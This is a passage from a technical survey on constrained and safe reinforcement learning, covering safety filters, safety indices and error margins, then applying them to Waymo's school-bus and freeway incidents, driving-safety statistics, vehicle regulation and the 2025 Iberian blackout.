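where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. An action is safe if $Q(s,a)\le 0$. The equation for $Q$ resembles the one that ordinary reinforcement learning solves, but it has a maximum where the ordinary one has a sum. Safe steps therefore cannot offset an unsafe one.

In the car example, the harm is minus the gap. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop under full braking. If the gap is 24 m, the harm now is −24, but the car would overrun the gap by 1 m, so $V=1$. If the gap is 30 m, the car would stop with 5 m to spare, so $V=-5$. Here $-V$ equals the earlier barrier function.

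Like a shield, an exact solution on a grid scales poorly to large systems. Neural networks can approximate $Q$ for much larger systems, but an approximation error can let an unsafe action through. Zhang's team train one network to estimate $Q$ and another to correct proposed actions, without a model of the robot's dynamics. A third network learns the task from the reward alone, with the filter switched on. In simulation, a humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region. With the filter, it reached a safety rate of 99.95% and earned 97% as much reward as it did without the filter.

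At the same failure rate per trip, the fleet of a million machines considered earlier would have 500 failures a day. Zhang and colleagues call their safety estimate practical rather than a formal certificate, partly because their training target discounts future harm.

Their filter also works in states where no action is safe. A filter that only projects actions onto the safe set cannot choose an action for the car at a gap of 24 m, because that set is empty. Zhang and colleagues train the correction network to stay close to the proposed action, with a heavy penalty for predicted harm. When harm is unavoidable, the penalty dominates and the filter selects an action close to the least harmful one, which for the car is full braking. After a strong push near a person, the humanoid stopped balancing and fell away from them.

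### Does a filter reduce reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that, contrary to a common assumption, blocking actions need not worsen a learner's performance. This holds if the filter blocks only actions that could lead out of the largest safe set. Such a filter leaves the actions of every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the highest reward with the filter equals the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter.

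Tests on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, reportedly produced no constraint violations during training. The filtered learner's final reward matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

The theorem does not cover stricter filters. If the designer assumes that the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the filter enforces a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s, so the learner can never try a policy that needs a 30 m gap. Li and colleagues raise this objection to methods that compute the safe actions in advance.

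Adding a filter only after training can also reduce reward. The policy may repeatedly propose an unsafe action that the filter overrides, and the filter minimises the change to each action rather than the loss of reward over time. Training with the filter in place lets the policy adapt to it.

### A multiplier for each state

A primal-dual method can also enforce a constraint at every step if it has a separate Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state $s$. With a single multiplier, caution on an empty motorway can offset danger at a crossing. Separate multipliers prevent this because danger at the crossing raises the penalty there, regardless of what happens on the motorway.

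This protection can reduce reward. In the earlier task with a left and a right state, applying the limit to each starting state separately lowers the best expected reward from 0.5 to 0.25.

A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so researchers train a neural network to output the multiplier for any state. Zhang and colleagues criticise this approach because updates to the policy and the multipliers keep counteracting each other, which makes training unstable. In states where no action is safe, the correct multiplier is infinite.

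Li and colleagues start from a multiplier for each time step instead. This would make the adjusted reward change over time, which standard algorithms don't allow. They prove that all the multipliers can share one value if meeting the cumulative constraint also guarantees meeting it at each step, which is what their clipping of safe costs to zero achieves. They then add a penalty on the square of each excess, so the reward becomes

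$$r-\lambda\,[c]_+-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,[c]_+^2,$$

where $c$ is the step's cost measured from its limit. The learner can raise the weight $\rho$ after each round of training. As $\rho$ grows without bound, the best policy for this reward approaches the reward of the best safe policy, provided that some optimal policy never exceeds the limit on any step. Their experiments needed fewer rounds than the ordinary Lagrangian method and had less total violation.

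### Learning with a safety index

A multiplier for each state is little help if the cost is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. The learner then receives no warning before a crash, and once it stops crashing it receives no further signal about where the danger lies. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace this cost with the change in a *safety index*, which rises as danger approaches. For collisions their index is

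$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the required distance, $\dot d$ the rate at which the distance changes, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are settings that a designer chooses. After each action the index must satisfy

$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\beta,\,0\}$$

for a small positive $\beta$. If the index is positive it has to fall, and otherwise it has to stay at or below zero.

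The choice of settings can double the gap the car must keep. With $\sigma=d_{\min}=0$ and $n=1$, approaching at 20 m/s raises the index by 20 per second, and full braking lowers it by $8k$ per second, so $k$ must be at least 2.5 to keep the index from rising under full braking. With $k=2.5$, the car must keep a gap of 50 m, twice its stopping distance. With $n=1/2$ and $k=0.25$, the required gap is exactly 25 m.

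The learner trains one network to predict the left side of the condition minus the right for any action, which requires only observed transitions and no model of the dynamics. Another network outputs a multiplier for each state, and the policy maximises reward minus the multiplier times the predicted excess. Ma and colleagues prove that the policy and multipliers converge to a locally optimal pair, assuming that a suitable action exists in every starting state and that the learning rates shrink at suitable relative speeds. The proof applies in the limit of endless training and does not cover violations before then.

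The tests used four tasks in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, in which a simple robot has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or entering hazardous areas. After a few violations early in training, the method's cost fell to zero and stayed there. CPO and two Lagrangian methods, all with a cost limit of zero, still violated the constraint occasionally. They sometimes earned more reward, partly by driving straight through hazards.

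Each point on these curves averages the last 20 episodes of five training runs, or 100 episodes in total. Zero violations in 100 episodes is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. A long stretch at zero is stronger evidence, but still far too little to establish a rate as low as one in a million.

A second experiment simulated traffic at a real intersection. The trained policy still had a cost rate of about 0.5%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other simulated vehicles driving into the car after it had stopped. They then ran the policy on the kind of computer installed in autonomous vehicles. A separate PC simulated the traffic, sent observations to this computer and received its steering and acceleration commands. In a left turn across an oncoming car, the policy either passed with a small clearance or braked and waited, while a CPO policy collided.

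They also added noise to the observations, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 m for other vehicles' positions and 5.6° for their headings, and the policy still met the condition on the index. This hardware-in-the-loop test confirms that the network runs on realistic hardware and tolerates some sensor noise, but not that the simulated cars and drivers behave like real ones.

### Searching for a cost function

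Ma and colleagues designed their index by hand. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) automates this step. It first confirms that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian keep violating a limit of zero on expected cost, although both can keep the average cost at 0.5 when that is the limit.

They then tried a negative cost limit, which no policy can meet if costs are never negative. With a limit of −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, and PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. Assigning a cost to every movement towards an obstacle cut violations to zero or nearly zero for both algorithms, but again lowered CPO's reward.

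AutoCost searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. The extra cost comes from a tiny neural network with 41 parameters, whose inputs are the robot's readings of nearby obstacles. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 50 random versions of the network.
2. Train a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each version.
3. Keep the 10% of versions with the fewest true violations. If more than 10% have none, keep those with the highest reward.
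4. Change their parameters at random to produce the next generation, and repeat.

Seven generations of this size take 700 training runs, many of them with violations, so the search is practical only in a simulator.

The best version penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, which amounts to a learned safety margin. With it, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations on the original task and on three others with different goals or obstacles. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, because CPO failed to learn the task. Reward generally fell. He and colleagues also tried setting the margin by hand at three times the normal size, which eliminated violations too but earned much less reward.

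During training, the total of the original and extra costs never reached its limit of zero, but the original cost did reach zero. The method therefore works somewhat like a tightened constraint, except that the designer finds the margin by experiment instead of deriving it from a bound. No theorem guarantees that the margin will be large enough for a new task.

### How accurate a model has to be

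The main objection to all these methods is that the model or learned certificate may be wrong. One reply is that a coarse model is enough if the designer can bound its error. Suppose a car's maximum braking is between 6 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, a filter designed for 6 m/s² requires a gap of 33.3 m, instead of the 25 m needed at 8 m/s², and is safe across the whole range. But if ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², a car with the same 33.3 m gap collides at about 16 m/s.

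In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) combine a rough model with a statistical estimate, learned from data, of the model's error. They then apply the barrier condition to a pessimistic prediction of the next state. If an action that satisfies this condition always exists, the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. If the condition sometimes fails by up to $\epsilon$, the system stays in a slightly larger set, where $h\ge-\epsilon/\eta$.

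Their rough model of a simulated pendulum overstated its mass and length by 40% each. Their model for the fourth car in a line of five ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. In both tasks the filtered learners stayed within the safety limits throughout training, while almost every car-following trial without the filter had collisions. The filter intervened less as the policy improved, and by the end of the pendulum task it was inactive. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a valid safe set, which is hard to compute for most systems.

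Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested a barrier filter whose model is learned entirely from data in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 random transitions, using extra features to capture nonlinear behaviour. They tightened the barrier condition by a margin equal to the 95th percentile of the prediction error on separate data. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation, averaged over three training runs. All the learners use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

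| Task | Error margin | Barrier filter | Lagrangian | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.0009 | 0% | 20.4% | 23.0% |
| Flying a quadrotor along a path | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Walking robot with a speed limit | 0.698 | 37.0% | 3.3% | 77.8% |
| Running robot with a speed limit | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% |

The filter worked only where the model was accurate. When a robot's foot hits the ground, its speed changes abruptly, and the linear model cannot predict this. The margin is then so large that often no action within the motors' limits satisfies the condition, and the filter has to relax the condition. Engineers can calculate the margin before training, which can show them that a filter is unlikely to work.

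The exact percentages are less reliable. For the walking and running robots, the other learners' cost per episode is 1,000 times their violation rate, as it would be if each violation added 1 to the cost and an episode lasted 1,000 steps. On that scale, the filter's costs of 66 and 191 would mean violation rates of 6.6% and 19.1%, far below those in the table. On the cart task, the filter's cost was 9.6, the same as without a constraint. The cart is supposed to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so within its limits it can't be more than 0.2 m from the nearer one, yet the reported minimum of the barrier function is about 1.94. The reported zero may therefore refer to a looser limit than the stated one.

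Tuning the filter on the walking robot was also difficult. Lowering $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.7 made the filter override 85% of actions, and the reward fell from about 2,600 to 26. At $\eta = 0.5$, the condition was usually impossible to meet, so the filter relaxed it and the robot broke the speed limit on 84.5% of steps. Each of these two lower settings was tested in only one training run.

Even an accurate model gives only a weak guarantee if its error margin comes from a percentile. A margin that covers 95% of predictions can fail on one step in 20. To keep the chance of any failure below 2% over 1,000 steps with two barriers, each prediction can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that reaching this rate would take at least about 100,000 test samples, and they had 2,000. The samples would also have to come from states the trained policy visits, but theirs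 came from random actions.

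## Constraint violations in autonomous driving

A driving policy has to satisfy many constraints at once, and the consequences of violating them can range from annoyed passengers, when the car brakes too sharply, to a death, when it brakes too late. The last column of the table gives the form of constraint that seems to fit each case best.

| Constraint | Example of a breach | What the harm depends on | Suitable form |
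|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting a pedestrian | Impact speed; often irreversible | No contact in any run, or a very small probability per trip |
| Distance | Following at 15 m when a safe stop needs 24 m | Size and duration of the shortfall | Limit at every time step |
| Lane | Drifting over the line | What is in the next lane | Limit at every time step, with exceptions |
| Traffic law | Passing a stopped school bus | Who is nearby; usually nothing happens | Limit at every time step |
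| Comfort | Braking sharply | Force and frequency | Limit on the average |

A per-step limit on braking force would make rides comfortable but forbid emergency stops, so the comfort constraint has to apply on average or rank below the other constraints. Collision avoidance is the clearest case of a hard limit. Kushwaha and colleagues class it as a constraint that must hold at every time step, often written as a minimum distance.

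Even collisions differ in severity. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of an impact at 6 mph. A cost function that assigns 1 to every collision treats the two impacts as equal.

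If the taxi had been travelling at 15.9 mph before the child appeared, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it just in time, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

### What the cited driving study permits

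When Bai and colleagues call violations in autonomous vehicles catastrophic, the driving study they cite is the one by Wen and colleagues. Its method, parallel constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), extends the CPO algorithm by using several learners that share one policy. Each update works as follows:

1. Every learner drives for a few steps with the shared policy.
2. From its own data, it looks for a change to the policy that raises the predicted reward, keeps the predicted risk within the limit and stays close to the old policy.
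3. If such a change exists, the learner's data count as feasible. Data from all learners train the networks that predict reward and risk, but only feasible data train the policy.
4. If no learner has feasible data, the update simply reduces the predicted risk.

A car that starts in a dangerous position has a high predicted risk even if the policy drives well elsewhere. In ordinary CPO, such a car can trigger an update that only reduces risk, which slows learning. PCPO avoids this, but its policy update leaves out the data from the most dangerous positions whenever at least one learner has feasible data.

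Wen and colleagues tested PCPO in two simulations. In the first, a car drives at 50 km/h around a closed road 3 m wide, and the policy controls only the steering. Leaving the lane has a cost of 100, the limit on expected discounted cost is 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Four cars learned in parallel, and none left the lane in any of the five training runs. With PPO, which has no constraint, the car left the lane several times before it learned to stay in it. PCPO also learned about 35% faster than CPO.

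The task is fairly easy because reward and safety hardly conflict. The reward falls with the square of the distance from the centre line, reaching −25 per step at the edge of the lane, so maximising reward already keeps the car away from the edge. All three methods eventually learned to stay in the lane. Five runs without an exit are also weak evidence of safety, since they rule out, with 95% confidence, only that the car would leave the lane in more than 45% of training runs.

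The limit allows much worse driving than the cars showed. If a car has the same chance of leaving the lane at every step, and leaving ends the episode, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit of 1 as long as that chance is at most about one in 2,000. At ten decisions a second, the car would leave the lane every 3.3 minutes, or every 2.8 km, on average. A policy that always leaves the lane also satisfies the limit if it does so at step 90 or later.

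In the second simulation, speed and safety conflict. Three vehicles approach a crossing without traffic lights, each on a fixed path, and a single policy sets the acceleration of all three. The policy earns a reward of 10 for each vehicle that gets across and another 10 for finishing the task, and loses 1 for every time step. Each collision adds a cost of 50, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 5.

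Under PCPO and CPO, the measured risk fell to around the limit of 5 and stayed there, while under PPO it remained at about 30. PCPO also reached the highest return, 0, compared with −5 for CPO and −15 for PPO.

A collision at the first step counts for 50, so a limit of 5 permits one in 10% of attempts. A collision at step 20 counts for only 17.9 after discounting, so the limit permits one in 28% of attempts. From step 45 onwards, the limit permits a collision in every attempt. If each attempt ends at its first collision, a policy with a risk of 5 collides in at least 10% of attempts, because no collision counts for more than 50.

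Wen and colleagues prefer a risk closer to the limit, because crossing quickly and crossing safely are partly incompatible. This is correct for their optimisation problem, where staying further below the limit loses reward. It is hard to accept for real traffic, because no city would license a system that crashed on one crossing in ten. They call their algorithm only approximately safe, but also conclude that it can guarantee safety constraints during learning for general driving tasks. Two simulations with limits this loose can't support that conclusion.

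Allowing only one collision in a million attempts would require a stricter limit of at most 0.00005. Nearly every batch of training data would then contain no collisions, so the risk network would have almost nothing to learn from. The simulation also gives one policy control of every vehicle at the crossing, whereas on a public road most other drivers are people whose actions the policy can only predict.

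### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Engineers can avoid estimating small probabilities by deriving a constraint from the physics of braking. *Responsibility-sensitive safety*, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, does this for the distance between vehicles. The required distance is the room a car needs to stop in time under the worst behaviour that a designer considers reasonable.

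Suppose one car follows another. The front car, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may even be accelerating at $a_{\max}$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The minimum safe distance is how far the rear car travels before stopping, minus how far the front car travels:

$$d_{\min}=\Big[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big]_+$$

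Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.4 m before it starts to brake and 38.5 m while braking. The front car stops after 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 23.9 m, or about 1.2 seconds of driving. If the gap falls below this, for example because another car cuts in, the rear car must brake until it has restored the distance.

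A safety filter can check this formula at every step, but its guarantee depends on the assumed numbers. If the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 43 m, and other drivers in busy traffic will keep moving into a gap that size.

If ice reduces both cars' braking to 2 m/s², the required distance is 25.9 m, hardly more than on a dry road, because the front car also takes longer to stop. But if only the rear car is on ice, the required distance rises to 101 m. The formula is most sensitive to the difference in braking between the two cars, and a car cannot directly measure how well the one in front can brake.

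The rules aim only to keep a car from being responsible for a collision. They cannot keep other vehicles from driving into it, as simulated vehicles did in the intersection test of Ma and colleagues. The distance formula also depends on knowing the position and speed of everything nearby, but the child in Santa Monica was hidden until she ran out. Another rule in the framework requires caution where the view is blocked, but someone still has to decide what speed to assume for a hidden child.

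### School buses and construction zones

An autonomous car can keep a safe distance from everything around it and still break traffic law. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report, and had no crashes or injuries on file (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

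NHTSA's inquiry, as defined in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), covers any case in which a Waymo vehicle passes a school bus while the stop arm is out. This is a per-step constraint with a limit of zero, regardless of speed, clearance or injuries.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software includes features that keep taxis from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a taxi waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the taxi moved off. A feature that enforced one constraint therefore caused the taxi to violate another. Waymo corrected the software so that waiting for the bus takes priority.

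Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The case illustrates how a regulator treats a breach that injures nobody. It is not evidence about whether a particular learning algorithm is safe, because the recall report does not mention reinforcement learning.

The average breach rate was low. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks come to fewer than one per 1,000 encounters, although some offences probably went without a citation. A policy with that rate would satisfy an expected-cost limit of 0.01 per encounter, and so would have zero constraint violation.

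Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally, and still decided on a recall. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating, shows how common the offence is. Five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as an empty Waymo taxi did, and there was no crash, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

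The cause in Austin was different from the one in the recall. The taxi stopped first and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, who wrongly answered that this was not a school bus with active signals. The taxi then drove on. A constraint on passing school buses can't prevent violations when the controller has wrong information about whether a school bus is there, just as a cost limit can't prevent them when the sensor misses the cost.

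By then, the corrected software had been in every affected vehicle for almost two months. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the correction had worked. It did so because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

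CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis in June 2026 because their software sometimes failed to recognise freeway construction zones. On 5 November, three Waymo taxis drove into an active zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety".

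Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It still stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Regulators have good reason to act before anyone is hurt. The law protects the space around a stopped school bus because children may step into it, and a driver who passes can't count on it being empty. Breaches are also frequent enough to reveal a fault within weeks, while waiting for injuries to reveal it could take years and would mean people getting hurt. Even a harmless breach is therefore useful as a warning, but a limit on the average violation ignores that warning as long as the average is low enough.

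### How much driving can prove

Driving without a death, like running trials without a crash, can only put an upper limit on the rate. If deaths occur at a constant rate of $p$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So after $n$ miles without a death, the death rate is at most $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*.

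Take 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average on US roads, as the human benchmark. To show that a fleet is no worse, it has to drive

$$n=\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million. Demonstrating a rate ten times lower than the benchmark takes 2.75 billion miles without a death, and a rate of zero would take infinitely many.

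In October 2025, Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and the software changes much faster than that. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks before the correction began to arrive, so it covered at most about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only fatality rates above 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the benchmark.

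Adding up miles across releases gives a larger total, but this is valid only if every release drives equally well. In the school bus case, they did not. According to NHTSA's recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so there was no sign of it in the more than 100 million miles that, by NHTSA's figures, Waymo's system had driven by then.

Less severe crashes are more common, so their rates are easier to measure. Waymo publishes figures for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

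| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The percentages in the first row imply only about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. With three events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

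The choice of benchmark is a more serious concern, because Waymo makes the comparison itself. It uses crash reports that it has to file with NHTSA and publishes the data so others can check the result. It adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% or so of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate in the last row would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

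These figures can't show how Waymo compares on deaths alone, because the most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if none of the three crashes had been fatal, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge the driving that California has restricted.

The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell. Similarly, a fleet that doubles its trips can cause twice the harm without violating a limit on expected cost per trip.

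Crash rates also leave out violations that don't cause a crash. In June 2026, CNN identified hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that Waymo called the issues largely isolated. A count of incidents without the number of miles driven can't establish a rate, but it can reveal faults that crash statistics miss. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break particular rules repeatedly.

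### Rules on acceptable risk

Lawmakers have not asked for zero risk either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. US law has no numerical safety target for driverless cars. A defect warrants a safety recall if it creates an unreasonable risk, even if it has not injured anyone.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. At an average speed of 30 mph, this is one death in 300 million miles, about a third of the benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet meets the EU criterion would take 900 million miles without a death.

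A designer could write this limit as an expected-cost constraint. In 2020, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 157 for automated lane keeping on motorways. It instead requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and that it comply with traffic rules. An investigator can apply both tests to a single event. A collision fails the first test if a competent driver could have avoided it, however many safe miles came before. A primal-dual algorithm that controls only an expected total could help a developer meet the European limit, but meeting the UN requirement takes a constraint on each manoeuvre.

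## Constraint violations in power systems

Grid operators also judge safety one event at a time. Under the *N−1 rule*, a grid with N elements in service must keep working after the loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power station, however unlikely that loss is. A grid of 1,000 elements that could survive only 999 of the possible losses breaks the rule, even though its average success rate is 99.9%.

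### What a grid has to keep within limits

| Quantity | Requirement | What happens outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Stay in a band around its nominal value at every point of the network | High voltage damages insulation, low voltage stalls motors, and equipment disconnects |
| Frequency | Stay close to 50 Hz in Europe | It falls when demand exceeds generation, and automatic systems cut off customers |
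| Line loading | Keep the current low enough that lines don't overheat | Lines sag or suffer damage, and protection disconnects them |
| Stability | Keep all generators turning in step and let oscillations die down | Parts of the grid lose synchronism and separate |

Engineers often state voltage *per unit*, as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 400 kV network, 1.05 per unit is 420 kV.

Voltage depends mainly on *reactive power*, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains as energy that flows back and forth twice in every cycle without doing useful work. By convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A transmission line does both. Its net consumption is roughly

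$$Q=X I^2-B V^2,$$

where $I$ is the current, $V$ the voltage, and $X$ and $B$ are fixed properties of the line. Halving the current cuts the first term to a quarter and hardly changes the second, so lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Sending reactive power over a long distance requires a large voltage difference, so operators have to control voltage locally.

### How one disconnection causes the next

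Protection relays disconnect equipment before it is damaged, but the rest of the grid then has to operate without it.

Suppose three parallel lines each carry 400 MW, within their 500 MW limits. If one fails, the other two have to carry 600 MW each, and when protection disconnects one of those, the last line has to carry 1,200 MW and disconnects too. To satisfy the N−1 rule, the operator has to keep the total at or below 1,000 MW before any failure. This is a tightened constraint whose margin is based on the flows after a failure instead of learning errors.

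High voltage can spread in a similar way. Many wind and solar plants absorb reactive power, which holds the voltage down. If high voltage disconnects one of these plants, the grid loses that absorption, and the lines that carried the plant's output become more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage further, which may disconnect another plant.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A cascade of this type blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in the early afternoon of 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The presentation of the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel found a combination of causes and listed no reinforcement-learning controller among them.

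The trouble began about half an hour earlier with two episodes of oscillation. Bialek attributes the first, at 0.63 Hz, to the controls of a renewable plant. The second, at 0.21 Hz, followed a familiar pattern, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. All three measures also raised the voltage.

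By 12:32, the oscillations had stopped and voltages had settled below 420 kV, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The table lists what happened next, based on that article and Bialek's account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units also drop out or reduce output. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
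| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
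| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, which was still exporting power, disconnects |

According to an early timeline reported by Carbon Brief, frequency fell to 48 Hz and automatic load shedding started. Load shedding cuts off customers to rebalance supply and demand, but here the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduced the current on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. The investigation found that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation. Full restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

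A controller that enforced Spain's official voltage limit would have reported no violation until it was too late. The limit on the 400 kV network was 435 kV, and Bialek notes that transmission voltages stayed below it until 12:33:18. By then, the three large disconnections had removed 2,010 MW. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some had protection that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

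The panel recommends that Spain adopt the range of 380 to 420 kV used elsewhere in Europe. This would lower the upper limit by 15 kV, tightening the constraint much as the margin $\kappa$ does in a primal-dual method. Reducing the upper limit might not have been enough to prevent the collapse, because voltages were already below 420 kV a little over a minute before it. The grid also needed equipment that could stop a rapid voltage rise.

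Much of the equipment in Spain could not do this. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was rising. About 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had to switch on the rest by hand, which they did not have enough time to do.

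Conventional generators were supposed to follow a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time. Because this requirement is an average, it has the same weakness as an expected-cost limit. A generator that followed its reference for 18 hours a day and deviated from it for six would comply, even if the grid collapsed during those six hours. Several large generators fell short of 75% and faced no financial penalty. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the large power companies in April 2026. Bialek reported in August that their outcome was still unknown.

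UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more *inertia*, the resistance of heavy rotating generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some early commentary had blamed the blackout on a shortage of inertia.

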